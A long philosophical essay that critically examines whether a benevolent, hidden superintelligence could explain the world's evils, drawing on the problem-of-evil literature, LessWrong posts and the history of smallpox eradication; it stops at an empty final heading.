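# Would a benevolent superintelligence leave the world looking just as it does now?

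## The argument and the problem of evil

The problem of evil is the question of whether the evil in the world rules out, or counts against, a good and powerful being in charge of it. Philosophers and theologians have asked this about God since antiquity. More recently, a few writers on artificial intelligence and simulated worlds have asked it about a superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Such a mind would be immensely powerful by our standards but still finite. It might be an alien machine, the author of a simulation we live in, or an AI that people built.

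Some of these writers suspect that a superintelligence already runs things here and means us well. The obvious objection is the state of the world, with its wars, childhood cancers and earthquakes. One answer is that a benevolent superintelligence might leave all of that in place, so that the world would look just as it does now. A superintelligence is benevolent, in the sense that matters here, if it wants the beings it affects to fare well and acts on that where it can. It is in control if it is able to prevent or change most large events on Earth, whether or not it ever does so. The argument then runs in four steps:

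1. A benevolent superintelligence in control of the world could have good reasons to permit the evils we see.
2. If it had those reasons, it would act as if it were absent.
3. So the world would look the same whether or not such a superintelligence was in control.
4. So the evil in the world is no evidence that none is in control.

The four steps are a reconstruction from forum posts and the much older literature on God and evil. No standard text sets the argument out this way, and no writer discussed below endorses all four steps. The idea has had little discussion even on LessWrong, a forum for rationality and AI where one would expect to find it. A post there, *Living in the shadow of superintelligence*, opens by remarking that the site had never systematically discussed whether we already live in some superintelligence's domain. It asks what the possibilities are, how probable they are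 and how they should affect our choices. The first reply was "Endless, negligible, and not at all." Another reader raised a version of the problem of evil, doubting that a superintelligence would bother to create "a medieval simulation with tons of suffering".

### From "could" to "would"

The phrase "the world would look the same" can express claims of very different strength. Let B be the hypothesis that a benevolent superintelligence is in control, and let E be the world as we observe it, with roughly this much good and this much evil.

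The compatibility claim, that B and the observed evil could both be true, is the weakest. One coherent story in which a benevolent ruler allows that evil is enough to establish it, even if the story is far-fetched.

The equal-likelihood claim is that the observed world is as probable with a benevolent superintelligence in control as without one. In symbols, P(E | B) = P(E | not-B).

The prediction claim is that a benevolent superintelligence would leave the world looking as it does, so P(E | B) is close to 1. If that is right, someone who knew only that B was true could have predicted something like our history.

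Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, shows which of these claims would support step 4:

odds on B after seeing E = odds on B before × P(E | B) / P(E | not-B)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If the equal-likelihood claim is true, the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, and the world's evil is no evidence for or against B. If the prediction claim is true, P(E | B) is close to 1. Since no probability exceeds 1, the ratio then cannot fall much below 1, so the evil we see could hardly count against B and might even count in its favour.

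The compatibility claim does not support step 4, because it allows P(E | B) to be tiny. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a world like ours has a probability of 1 in 100 under a benevolent superintelligence and 1 in 2 otherwise. Then B and the evil are compatible, but a person who began with even odds on B should end with odds of 1 to 50, or a probability of about 2 per cent.

Premise 1 is that a benevolent superintelligence *could* have good reasons, which establishes only the compatibility claim. Premise 2 is conditional on those reasons, and step 3 drops the condition although no one has shown that it holds. By analogy, a doctor who walks past a man lying on the pavement could have an excellent reason, such as a worse emergency round the corner, so her walking past does not prove her callous. But callous people do this more often than kind ones, so a witness who knew nothing else about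 her would be right to think a little less of her.

David Hume drew much the same distinction in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). His sceptical character Philo concedes that providence may have good reasons not to step in, and that merely supposing so may be enough to "save" the belief that God is good, but never enough to "establish" it. Someone already convinced of a benevolent power can attribute evils to reasons that human minds fail to grasp, but Hume argued that a person without that conviction has to infer the goodness of superior powers "from what he knows, not from what he is ignorant of". Step 4 is a weaker claim than the belief Philo was attacking, since it only denies that evil counts against a benevolent ruler, but supposing that good reasons may exist is not enough to establish it either.

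Premise 2 has a further gap, because a reason to permit an evil is not necessarily a reason to act as if absent. A ruler might have reason to let human wars run their course but no reason to conceal its existence or withhold a cure for malaria. To explain why the ruler would seem absent, the argument also needs a motive for hiding that is strong enough to govern nearly everything the ruler does.

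### What philosophers mean by the problem of evil

In this debate, "evil" means anything bad that happens, including small harms. Philosophers distinguish moral evil, which comes from the choices or failings of agents, such as murder, torture and neglect, from natural evil, which has other causes. Standard examples of natural evil are earthquakes, disease and the suffering of wild animals. The two can overlap, since a drought kills far more people where a government has stolen the grain, but the distinction matters because the most popular defense of God applies much better to moral evil.

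The oldest surviving Western form of the puzzle is traditionally attributed to the Greek philosopher Epicurus. A god who wants to prevent evil but cannot is weak, and one who can but does not want to is malicious. If a god both can and wants to, it is hard to see where evil comes from. In *The Problem of Evil*, van Inwagen (2005) summarizes the modern version: if God existed, he would be all-powerful and morally perfect, such a being would not allow evil, and we observe evil, so God does not exist.

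Taken strictly, that is a logical argument from evil, which tries to show that God and evil cannot both exist, just as a married bachelor cannot exist. A single counterexample would refute it. Philosophers call such a counterexample a defence, meaning a story in which God and evil coexist without contradiction. The story need not be true or even likely. In the best-known example, the free-will defence, Alvin Plantinga argues that even an omnipotent being cannot make a person choose freely and also determine what they choose, so a world with free creatures may contain wrongdoing that God could not remove without removing their freedom. Most philosophers now think that defences defeat the logical argument.

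A theodicy aims to give the actual reason a good and powerful being has for permitting evil, and it has to be plausible, whereas a defence only has to be consistent. Premise 1 of the superintelligence argument is a defence in this sense, but its supporters often treat it as if it were a theodicy.

Theodicies are needed because of the other main form of the problem, the evidential argument from evil. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil* describes evidential arguments as attempts to show that the evil in the world makes a perfect God unlikely, setting aside any evidence that favours one. A defence does not answer these arguments, because it shows only that such a God is possible, and they are compatible with that.

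"The Problem of Evil and Some Varieties of Atheism", a 1979 paper by the American philosopher William Rowe, contains the evidential argument that philosophers discuss most. The argument has two premises. The first is that there are instances of intense suffering that an omnipotent, omniscient being could have prevented without losing some greater good or permitting some evil equally bad or worse. The second is that an omniscient, wholly good being would prevent any intense suffering it could, unless doing so meant losing such a good or permitting such an evil. If both are true, no omnipotent, omniscient and wholly good being exists. Philosophers now call the kind of suffering described in the first premise gratuitous evil.

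Rowe's example is a fawn. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a distant forest and starts a fire, which traps the animal and burns it horribly. It lies in agony for days and then dies. Nobody learns of it, so nobody grows in courage or compassion because of it. As far as anyone can tell no good depended on it, and an omnipotent being could have spared the fawn the burning or at least the days that followed. Looking back, Rowe (2006), in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, put the suffering at five days and pointed to the feature that makes the case awkward for the free-will defence, which is that people do not credit fawns with free will. Lightning has none either. (He also joked that his career had gone downhill ever since 1979, because nothing else he wrote drew anything like the same attention.)

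The argument is valid, so critics have to reject a premise. A few theists, including van Inwagen, deny that a good God would have to prevent every gratuitous evil. Most of the debate is over whether any gratuitous evils exist. Rowe could not prove that the fawn's agony served no purpose, but he argued that it probably served none, since we can find no good that required it. He added that even if this fawn's suffering did serve a purpose, it would be astonishing if every case of intense suffering did. Charles Darwin had raised the question of how much suffering there is a century earlier, when he asked in his autobiography what advantage there could be in the sufferings of millions of lower animals "throughout almost endless time".

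Rowe aimed his argument at a God without limits, but much of it also applies to a superintelligence, because ending the fawn's pain takes little power. A passing ranger with a rifle could have done it on the first day. A mind that can redirect most large events on Earth and wants sentient creatures to fare well would leave the fawn suffering only if it had a reason to or lacked some ability the ranger has.

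### The Alpha Omega Theorem

Darklight's *The Alpha Omega Theorem* (2017) comes closest to stating the argument explicitly. Darklight, a LessWrong user, posted it there on 11 February with the subtitle "How to Make an A.I. Friendly with the Fear of God". It is not a mathematical theorem, and readers voted it down. Darklight has since called it "an obscure idea" and has used it as a trick question for chatbots, which tended to answer with made-up nonsense.

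Darklight wrote the post for a future superintelligent AI, "Beta Omega", to try to give it a reason to treat people well. The reason is that an older and stronger superintelligence, "Alpha Omega", may already be in charge. In the weak version of the theorem, the chance that some benevolent superintelligence already rules the universe is greater than zero, and in the strong version it is greater than one half. From either version, Darklight derives a "friendliness corollary" that working against Alpha Omega's goals is futile, so Beta Omega does best to adopt benevolent goals itself.

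The argument rests on three assumptions. Darklight supports the assumption that an Alpha Omega exists by asking how likely it is that the new superintelligence would be the first anywhere. If one can arise, others probably have. The question is fair, but it gives only weak support, because nobody knows how often intelligent life arises or how often it goes on to build such a machine.

The assumption that Alpha Omega is dominant rests on its head start and on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that if advanced civilisations run great numbers of simulated minds like ours, then most minds like ours are simulated. In that case, the newcomer may well be living inside the older mind's computer.

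The assumption of benevolence is the one that bears on the problem of evil, and it has the least support. Darklight reasons that because so great a power has let humans exist, they probably serve its purposes somehow, and it is therefore friendly to them "in a very basic sense". But a farmer is friendly to his pigs by that standard, and serving a ruler's purposes doesn't mean the ruler wants you to fare well. Darklight admits that this kind of friendliness falls short of perfect goodness. Darklight adds in a postscript that Alpha Omega need not be omnipotent either, only stronger than any newcomer, and claims that this limit on its power lets the theorem avoid the problem of evil.

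The theorem can also serve its purpose with a very weak claim. One reader of the post pointed out that the AI would not have to believe any of it. If the AI would give up almost nothing by sparing humanity (a planet's worth of atoms, in a universe full of them), then even a minute probability of a watching judge could persuade it to do so. The threat may require only that this probability is not zero. That claim is nearly empty, since almost anything that involves no contradiction has a non-zero probability. Someone who wants to know what the world's evil shows about its ruler needs a stronger claim.

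The original post hardly mentions evil. The subject came up when a reader objected that we see no sign of a superintelligence acting in our world, so either none dominates our region of the galaxy or the one that does is "at best willfully indifferent" to us. Darklight answered with premise 1, that the present state of things might be "a necessary evil", already optimised for the future majority of sentient beings in ways we cannot yet know. Elsewhere in the thread, Darklight suggested that a superintelligence might stay hidden because people who knew of it would flatter it and come to depend on it, and because nobody can attack an entity they are not sure exists.

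Seven years later, Darklight (2024) returned to the question in *Why There Is Hope for an Alignment Solution* and came closer to premise 2 than anyone else has. A hidden ruler might interfere all the time, as long as it could always deny it. For example, it could delay a driver by five seconds so that he misses a crash, rather than pull him from the wreck. The model is the Allies' handling of Enigma, the German cipher machine, in the Second World War. After breaking the cipher, they acted on what they learned only some of the time, so that their successes would look like chance to the Germans.

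The Enigma comparison is a good one, but it supports a weaker claim than premise 2. The Allies broke Enigma to use what they learned, and each use changed what happened. A ruler who quietly prevents some car crashes leaves a world with fewer car crashes, even if nobody can see that anyone intervened. The argument from evil is about the amount of suffering, which a ruler could reduce while staying hidden.

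### The reply that it proves too much

The theorem was supposed to yield an AI that is kind to people. The sharpest criticism came from a commenter, who thought that, if the theorem worked, it would make just as good a case for an AI that leaves every misery alone. Suppose that a dominant superintelligence exists. The universe must already suit its goals, or the superintelligence would have changed it. Humans exist, so the superintelligence must want them to exist, and the new AI had better not kill them. But many humans are miserable. By the same reasoning, the superintelligence must want that too, and the new AI had better not make them happy.

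Darklight disputed that most people are miserable, citing the low suicide rate among other things, and took human progress as a clue to what the ruler wants. A reader of the 2024 post took the same worry further, suggesting that the ruler may have arranged a sequence of species in which humans are just the latest, as the dinosaurs once were, and that it would then be unclear whether we should even dare to try to survive.

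The commenter's reply weakens more than the theorem, because it exposes a double standard among defenders of a hidden benevolent ruler. The state of the world counts as evidence of the ruler's wishes when Darklight infers friendliness from human existence, but it stops counting when the subject is misery, because the ruler may then have reasons we cannot know. If the world does reveal the ruler's wishes, the fawn in the fire is evidence of them too. If it does not, human survival is no sign of benevolence, and the same four steps would equally support a malevolent superintelligence that permits friendship and music for sinister reasons of its own.

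Cannon (2012), in *Would It Be Moral to Create a World like Ours?*, avoids the double standard because he does not start by inferring the ruler's character from the world. Lincoln Cannon, who writes on religion and technology, trusts as a matter of faith that our world was made by a compassionate "posthumanity", meaning beings who have developed far beyond the human condition. He asks what such a creator would have to be like. He thinks no specific evil is justified, but the *risk* of evil may be, if good is impossible without that risk. He concludes from the evils we observe that either there is no compassionate creator or avoiding evil is not that creator's main concern. The only compassionate creator he can reconcile with the full extent of evil is one that wants to create other compassionate creators, independent of itself, and gradually lets go of them as a parent does.

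This is a careful version of the compatibility claim. Cannon allows that there may be no creator, and he makes his creator fit the evidence by assuming it has one particular aim. The essay doesn't estimate how likely a benevolent creator is to have that aim, which a reader who doesn't share his trust will want to know.

### Three kinds of ruler

Darklight and Cannon have different beings in mind, and how much evil a defender must explain depends on which being it is.

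A ruler from elsewhere would have arrived when the Earth already existed. Darklight includes alien superintelligences, time travellers and visitors from parallel worlds in this category. According to the 2024 post, the universe is 13.8 billion years old and the Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce a species that can build advanced AI, which leaves about 9.3 billion years in which other planets could have done so first. Such a ruler would be responsible for what it has allowed since it arrived, but not for designing predation or cancer.

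A simulator, meaning whoever runs a computer simulation that contains conscious beings, is much closer to the God of the traditional problem. It chose the rules, or at least chose to run them, so the earthquakes are its doing as well as the wars. In *Natural Evil*, the philosopher Dainton argues that natural evil becomes a much smaller problem if world-makers who are not divine are a real possibility, since nobody supposes that such makers must be perfect. The essayist Philosophy Bear, in *Theodicy and the simulation hypothesis*, asks whether it follows that our simulators are bad people. In the thread under Darklight's first post, one reader suggested why a simulator might want to look absent. If the simulation is a test of how an AI treats people, a world without suffering would reveal the test to the AI. This is an argument that a simulator would leave the world looking as it does, not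 only that it could, but it assumes the simulator cares more about the test than about the people in it.

Darklight calculated the probability that some hidden superintelligence exists. If aliens, time travellers and simulators each have a 50 per cent chance of being real, the probability that at least one is real is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. This is correct if the three are independent. But the 50 per cent is assumed rather than estimated, and with 1 per cent each the same formula gives about 3 per cent. Neither result includes the chance that the being is benevolent.

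A defender of the AI's benevolence has the least to explain if the AI was built on Earth, because it can't be blamed for evils that came before it, such as Rowe's fawn, the Black Death and the whole history of predation. The defender has to account only for the evils that continued after it took control. This is also the only setting in which people remember the world before the AI. If such an AI were in control today, the claim that the world looks the same would mean that wars, epidemics and fires continued at much their old rate after a mind that wanted its fellow creatures to do well became able to stop most of them.

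## How much power and goodness the argument assumes

Darklight's claim that a ruler of limited power avoids the problem of evil goes back at least to Hume's *Dialogues*. Cleanthes, a character who believes in a designer, suggests no longer calling that designer "infinite". He concedes that nobody can reconcile any evil with an author of nature of unlimited goodness and power. But if that author were only "finitely perfect", far above mankind but still constrained, it would sometimes have to choose a lesser evil to avoid a greater one, and the result might be "just such a world as the present".

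That "might" makes it a claim about compatibility, whereas Philo's answer is about prediction. He says that someone who had never seen the world, if assured that a very good, wise and powerful though finite being had made it, would never guess that it was so full of misery. Philo thinks the being's finitude changes very little. Whether he is right about a superintelligence depends on how limited it is.

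### What a finite ruler can plead

A finite ruler has excuses that God lacks. It may have arrived late, or found the world already made. Helping us may use energy or attention that it needs for a worse problem elsewhere. It may make mistakes, or it may have an enemy. The article *John Stuart Mill on "Nature"* quotes Mill's view that the only acceptable moral theory of creation is one in which the good principle "cannot at once and altogether subdue the powers of evil".

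The philosopher Philip Goff is the best-known recent defender of a limited God. In *A God of Limited Power* (2024), he suggests that God may be able to build only from simple beginnings. On this view, God wished for another way to produce intelligent life but could only set up the right physics and let evolution run, with all the suffering that entails.

Goff's limit on God's power explains a lot of evil, but only because it is so specific. His God can start a universe but apparently cannot intervene afterwards to fix things. This limit can't apply to the superintelligence in the argument, because a ruler in control is able to intervene.

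As Michael Tooley rightly argues in an encyclopedia article also called *The Problem of Evil*, evil is no argument against a good deity too remote from Earth to prevent it. (A reader of Darklight's post similarly suggested that we might live at the edge of the ruler's territory, and that it has easier places to get its resources elsewhere.) But the argument from evil returns in a slightly different form, Tooley notes, if a deity well short of omnipotence knows about many of our evils and could step in to prevent them. The argument then starts from the evils that this deity could have prevented, rather than from the existence of evil as such, so we have to ask which evils those are.

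### Smallpox

Smallpox gives a fairly clean test, because we know what it took to eradicate it. It was a viral disease that covered the body in pus-filled bumps. According to the World Health Organization (WHO) overview *Smallpox*, it killed up to 30 per cent of the people who caught it and had existed for at least 3,000 years. The scientific review *40 Years without Smallpox* says it killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. Our World in Data cites the same figure from Donald Henderson, who directed the WHO eradication programme, and notes that he also estimated that the disease killed half a billion people or more in its last hundred years.

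The tools that ended smallpox were simple. In 1796 the physician Edward Jenner discovered that infecting people with cowpox protected them against smallpox, and in the 1950s Leslie Collier worked out how to make a vaccine that survived tropical heat. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) dates the worldwide programme to a 1958 decision of the World Health Assembly. Progress was slow, and WHO launched an intensified campaign in January 1967. That year there were still more than 10 million cases and 2 million deaths. Health workers vaccinated whole populations, showed people pictures of the disease in markets, searched from house to house and contained each outbreak. The last natural case was in Somalia on 26 October 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated on 8 May 1980.

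WHO's press note *Statue commemorates smallpox eradication* (2010) puts the cost of the programme from 1967 to 1980 at about US$300 million. That is roughly one dollar, in the money of the time, for each person smallpox had killed that century. The countries where the disease was endemic paid two thirds of it. Even this overstates the burden, since *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes Henderson as saying that, with few exceptions, those countries spent little more on eradication than they had already been spending on control. WHO estimates that the world has saved more than a billion dollars a year since, enough to recover the programme's cost in about four months.

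If human agencies could eradicate smallpox with vaccination and house calls, a mind able to dominate a planet could have done it sooner. It could have started without inventing anything exotic, by telling one physician about cowpox a few centuries before Jenner.

Process theists limit God's power differently, holding that God acts on the world by persuasion and does not control events outright. *The Problem of Evil in Process Theism and Classical Free Will Theism* observes that the problem of evil looks far less acute for such a God. It looks no less acute for a superintelligence, which is supposed to be extremely good at persuasion. In 1966, when the malaria programme was going badly, the head of WHO, Marcelino Candau, believed that eradicating a disease was impossible, as Henderson recalls in the interview *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*. UN News' *Lessons from 40 year 'victory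 over smallpox' can be used to combat coronavirus today* reports WHO's count of 184 years from Jenner's vaccine to eradication. A superhumanly persuasive mind should have been able to win people over sooner.

The other excuses are no better. A rival strong enough to stop a superintelligence from ending smallpox should also have been able to stop WHO, which did end it. Philo's more general objection to the idea of warring powers was that the laws of nature are too uniform to show any sign of a fight. Any finite mind can make mistakes, but this one would have lasted some three thousand years before human beings corrected it in about ten.

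Late arrival does excuse a superintelligence from blame for smallpox, whether it took control in 1985 or people built it this century. But the persistence of other diseases would still need explaining. *Reply to: Rethinking disease eradication* describes two eradication campaigns that were unfinished when it was published. The polio campaign had run for 32 years and cost US$17 billion up to 2019. The campaign against Guinea worm, a parasite with no vaccine or treatment, had run for 35 years and cost US$500 million. Both diseases are harder to eradicate than smallpox was, but a mind that could redirect most large events on Earth should be able to do it.

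Smallpox was an unusually easy target, as a defender could point out. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* lists the reasons: the virus infected only humans, so no animals could bring it back; it did not linger unseen in people who had recovered; anyone could recognise it; and a single dose of vaccine gave lasting protection. The case therefore tells us little about whether a ruler could abolish cancer or earthquakes. But limited power does not excuse a ruler for leaving easily removed evils in place.

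Another possible reply is that the superintelligence did end smallpox by working unseen through WHO, much as Darklight's hidden ruler delays a driver by five seconds. Nothing rules this out. But anyone who credits it with the eradication of smallpox, declared in 1980, accepts that it had the power to end the disease, and then has to explain why it waited while hundreds of millions of people died. It may have wanted us to do it ourselves, but that explanation depends on its motives, and the claim under test was that its limited power is a sufficient explanation.

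### What limited power excuses

Limited power excuses an evil only if preventing it would have taken more power than the defender already says the ruler has. Darklight's argument requires Alpha Omega to be so strong that a newly built superintelligence would find resistance futile, and it is odd for a ruler that strong to be unable to stop a virus. The defender can always say the ruler has less power. But a ruler too weak to have ended smallpox is weaker, at least in this respect, than the World Health Organization was in 1967, and it makes little sense to say that such a ruler controls the world.

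Ignorance would not excuse such a being either. Tooley points out that we know about many of these evils, so a being only as well informed as we are would know about them too.

A more careful version of the excuse is that the ruler has enough power to prevent any one of these evils, but not all of them. I think this is the best defense that appeals to limited power, and it would explain why some evils remain.

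Limited power doesn't explain which evils remain. A ruler with limited power would deal first with the evils that take the least effort to prevent relative to the harm they do, and the harder ones would remain. Smallpox was about as easy to prevent as a great evil can be, yet it lasted until people dealt with it. Tooley notes that human suffering bears no apparent relation to how good people are, but a very clear relation to the wealth and medical knowledge of their societies. We would expect this pattern if human beings are the ones preventing suffering.

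Philo gave his own examples of interventions that would take little effort. A few small touches to the infant brain of Caligula, a Roman emperor notorious for cruelty, might have turned him into a Trajan, one of the better emperors. One wave a little higher than the rest could have drowned Julius Caesar and ended his ambitions. A handful of such events would change the world greatly, and nobody would notice anything unusual about them.

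### What "benevolent" has to mean

A defender who gives up on power can turn to goodness. A benevolent mind wants the beings it affects to fare well, but benevolence alone doesn't settle how it weighs one being against another. Moghri, in *The Best Possible World, But Not For Us*, says that a perfectly benevolent God would desire the greatest good and want the best for every human being. Those two desires can conflict, and how a mind resolved the conflict would affect how it treated us.

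A mind that maximises total welfare would have ended smallpox early, unless the deaths produced a larger benefit that it could not get with less harm. It would also care about Rowe's fawn, and since wild animals vastly outnumber people, relieving their suffering might be most of its work. Clumsy interference in an ecosystem could do more harm than good, which is a reason to be careful about abolishing predators, but not a reason to leave a burned fawn in agony for five days. This mind is alarming because it is indifferent to who suffers. Tooley imagines a billion units of natural evil, first spread thinly over trillions of ecstatically happy people and then concentrated on one innocent person. If the totals match, a pure maximiser has no preference between the two.

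A mind that respects rights has a reason to limit how it intervenes. Goff's *Purposeful universe* recalls the standard example of a doctor who could save five patients by killing a sixth and harvesting the organs. The doctor has no right to do this, and Goff thinks God would likewise have no right to cause or allow natural disasters for a greater good, because the victims have rights to health and security. Soviet Russia made smallpox vaccination mandatory in 1919. A ruler that respects rights might refuse to vaccinate people by force, but it could still offer the vaccine to anyone who wanted it. As for animals, much depends on whether it thinks they have rights, but putting out a forest fire wouldn't violate anyone's rights.

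If respecting rights meant only leaving others alone, a superintelligence could respect them and still permit everything we see, but that would make it only harmless, not benevolent.

Darklight's preferred explanation is a mind that cares mainly about the future, since most of the people who will ever live have probably not been born yet. Smallpox is hard to reconcile with this view. Eradication lasts, so the sooner it happens, the more future people it benefits, and a mind devoted to them would have had strong reason to eradicate the disease early. To justify the delay, a defender would need to identify a specific way in which smallpox benefited later generations.

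A mind that cares mainly about non-human beings fits the history of smallpox better, because the virus infected only humans and such a mind had no direct reason to end it. But it fits the suffering of the fawn, and of all the animals that lived before humans, worse than any of the other minds do. A mind that cares only about beings elsewhere would not have stopped smallpox or saved the fawn, but it would not be benevolent towards anyone on Earth.

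The defender can avoid all these difficulties by refusing to say what benevolence involves. Whatever happens, the defender can then say that the ruler acted on its own conception of the good. This secures the equal-likelihood claim, but only because calling the ruler "benevolent" no longer implies anything about what it would do. The defender would say the same thing if smallpox had killed twice as many people, or if WHO had failed to eradicate it.

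It also doesn't help to say that such an intelligent mind must have worked out the right values. Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) argues that a superintelligence would have to learn its complicated goals by reasoning towards a coherent set, and that this makes an ethical superintelligence more probable than Nick Bostrom allows. But Petersen also acknowledges an objection from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thinks there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula, bent on maximising suffering. If Petersen is right, the ruler is more likely to be ethical, and we should be more surprised that it did nothing about smallpox.

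### Whether letting humans exist is enough

Darklight asks for much less than any of this, only that humanity should have some place in the ruler's plans.

Darklight's standard for friendliness is so weak that we count as friendly to smallpox, just as the farmer counts as friendly to his pigs. WHO's member states once decided to destroy the remaining stocks of the virus in June 1999, but laboratories in the United States and Russia have kept them for research on vaccines and treatments. We could destroy the virus but choose to let it exist, and it serves our purposes.

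A ruler that merely keeps humanity alive could still treat us in almost any way. Its existence is therefore easy to reconcile with the world's evil, but we have no reason to expect it to be kind.

### Creators and bystanders

What a benevolent ruler owes us also depends on whether it made the world or found it. Suppose a traveller in the 1960s walks into a village where smallpox has just broken out, with enough freeze-dried vaccine in her bag for everyone. She did not bring the disease and has not promised to help. If she walks on, she still does something badly wrong, because helping would take only an afternoon. Her duty weakens as the sacrifice grows, and few people would condemn her for refusing if helping meant giving up her life.

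A superintelligence from elsewhere is in the traveller's position, except that helping would use a much smaller share of its resources. Like the traveller, it is not to blame for an outbreak that began before it arrived, but it is to blame if it leaves without helping.

A creator is more to blame, since it partly caused the outbreak. Limited power is also a weaker excuse for a creator than it first appears. Hume's Philo remarks that nobody thinks a builder prudent if he starts a project he lacks the resources to finish. He adds that if the author of nature had very limited power, it would have done better to make fewer animals and equip them more generously, as an indulgent parent would. Philo also compares the world to a badly designed house. The architect might prove that moving any one door would make the house worse, but we would still blame him for not drawing up a better plan.

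Goff's point about rights also applies more strongly to creators than to bystanders. A creator that builds earthquakes into its world exposes people to them without their consent, while a bystander who fails to stop an earthquake neglects a duty to help but does not impose the danger.

Goff suggests the one excuse that only a creator can offer, that it was this world or nothing. If the only process that could produce people would also produce smallpox, starting that process might still have been right. But this justifies making the world, not leaving it alone afterwards. Once the villagers exist and have fallen ill, a creator that is still in control can help them as easily as the traveller can, and has a further reason to do so because it put them there.

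## Whether a benevolent superintelligence would refrain from helping

The traveller who carries vaccine past a sick village would have a better excuse than the trouble of stopping if she believed the villagers were better off without her help. If a superintelligence believed something similar about us, it would have a reason not to help even if it could end every war and disease tomorrow. Defenders of God have long looked for such reasons, and their main candidates are that help would take away our free choice, stunt our characters or make nature unreliable. Political philosophers add that a powerful helper would be our master.

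Examples show how much evil each reason covers. Suppose a man stabs his neighbour to death over a debt, a six-week-old baby dies of an infection, and earthquakes of equal strength strike an empty desert one year and a crowded city the next.

### Free choice

The philosopher Pereboom explains that Plantinga offers his free-will defence only as a possible story. A benevolent superintelligence would need an actual reason to refrain from helping, but one is not hard to find. Most people would rather run their own lives, mistakes included, than have someone else decide how they act, and a superintelligence that wanted them to fare well would presumably care about that.

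Whether such help would take away our freedom depends on what freedom is. Compatibilists hold that people act freely when they do what they want and nothing stops them, even if earlier causes fixed what they would want. On that view, a skilled enough superintelligence could prevent murder without taking away anyone's freedom, by giving everyone kind desires and letting them act on those desires. Van Inwagen objects by pointing to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which the rulers condition the lower castes from before birth to want to do as they are told. These people always do what they want, but it would be very odd to call them free. If van Inwagen is right, a benevolent superintelligence has good reason not to change our desires.

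A benevolent superintelligence could respect a man's freedom to choose and still prevent a murder. It could let him decide to kill his neighbour, pick up the knife and set off, and then make him slip on the stairs. In *Is a Good God Logically Possible?*, Sterba grants that freedom may justify leaving a wrongdoer's imaginings, intentions and even first steps alone. He questions only whether it justifies allowing the last stage, when the consequences fall on a victim. The murder ends all of the victim's choices, so it would be strange for a superintelligence that cared about freedom to hold back at that point.

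A defender can reply that if every attempted murder failed, people would notice, and eventually nobody could seriously intend a murder, any more than they can intend to fly by flapping their arms. That would be a loss of freedom of a kind. But this is an argument only against stopping all murders, because a superintelligence could stop half of them and people could still intend murder.

Free choice is an even weaker explanation for the baby's death, because nobody chose it. Plantinga suggests that free non-human spirits might be responsible for natural evils. Applying this idea to a superintelligence would require believing in a rival power that spreads infections but often can't stop antibiotics from curing them.

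The earthquakes are a harder case. Van Inwagen tells a story about Earthquake Country, a region where nobody lived because everybody knew about the earthquakes. Then prospectors found gold. People who were not in need moved there to get rich, many with their families, and earthquakes killed or maimed a lot of them. The story shows that people's choices can be partly to blame for the harm a natural event does, since an earthquake that kills people in a city would have harmed nobody if the land had been left empty.

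But the prospectors' children made no such choice. Neither did most people in real cities near faults, who were born there or came to find work. They also cannot know when an earthquake will strike. A warning the night before would leave them all free to stay. Such information adds to people's freedom, so a ruler that valued free choice would have a reason to give it.

### Growth of character

The British philosopher John Hick argued that God meant the world to be a place of "soul-making" rather than comfort, where immature creatures become good by coping with real difficulties. People cannot learn courage without danger, or compassion if nobody suffers, and Hick thought that a character someone has worked for is worth more than one that comes ready-made. Parents who do everything for their children often regret it, and a superintelligence could likewise conclude that too much help would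 keep people from developing good character.

Some people who have suffered terribly agree with Hick. Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Russian novelist, blessed the prison where he had lain on rotting straw, because he had learned there that the point of life was to mature the soul, not to prosper. He also imagined the dead replying that this was easy for him to say, since he had come out alive.

That reply applies to the murder, which ends the victim's development. His family may grow wiser, or they may drink themselves to death. The baby never had a character to develop, so the benefit could only go to other people, and a ruler that let her die to improve her parents would be using her as a means to teach them. The city earthquake gives thousands of people a chance to be brave, but it kills many of them before they can act.

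Hick knew that suffering often crushes people, and he expected soul-making to continue after death. A superintelligence that did not create us has no afterlife to offer, so it would have to justify each death by its effects on Earth.

A benevolent superintelligence could also rely on milder hardships to build character. People learn patience from teaching, courage from climbing mountains and compassion from looking after an elderly father, and a world without murder or fatal infections in infancy would still have disappointment, rivalry, grief and hard work. Building character is a good reason not to remove every difficulty, but anyone who uses it to explain the baby's death has to show that these other difficulties would not have been enough. The generations of parents who have raised children without burying one do not seem noticeably worse people than those who came before.

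### Dependable laws

People can plan only if the world works the same way tomorrow as it does today. Nobody could cook, build or practise medicine if fire burned or failed to burn depending on who stood near it. Richard Swinburne, another British philosopher of religion, adds that people learn how to harm and protect each other by seeing what natural evils such as diseases and falling rocks do, and that this knowledge gives them serious choices to make.

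Van Inwagen applies the point about regularity to animals. In *The Problem of Evil* he suggests that any world with creatures as conscious as the higher mammals must either contain a great deal of suffering or be "massively irregular", with God constantly interrupting the ordinary course of nature. He thinks such irregularity would be at least as great a defect as the suffering. In *Peter Van Inwagen on the Problem of Evil* (2008), Rowe allowed that it might be logically possible that even an omnipotent being could not have made a world with somewhat less prolonged animal suffering, but said this was hardly an adequate answer to the evidential argument.

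The appeal to regular laws is even weaker for a superintelligence that lives in our universe. God's interventions are supposed to be miracles, so it makes sense to worry that too many would make nature undependable. A superintelligence could help without miracles, as doctors and engineers do. An antibiotic kills bacteria by ordinary chemistry no matter who supplies it, and nature has stayed dependable even though hospitals help people all the time.

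This settles the case of the baby. The same behaviour of rock under pressure produces both earthquakes, and a ruler that valued regularity would have a good reason not to exempt cities. But van Inwagen himself observes that the evil is the suffering and death an earthquake causes, not the earthquake itself. The laws of geology do not determine how many people are asleep under heavy roofs when the ground moves. A ruler could have reduced the harm without changing those laws, by forecasting the earthquake or by giving people advice on building a few centuries early.

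Swinburne is right that we need to find out what is dangerous, but a superintelligence could tell us. Even if we learn better from experience than from being told, we would learn nearly as much from a few hundred deaths from an infection as from a few million.

### Freedom from a master

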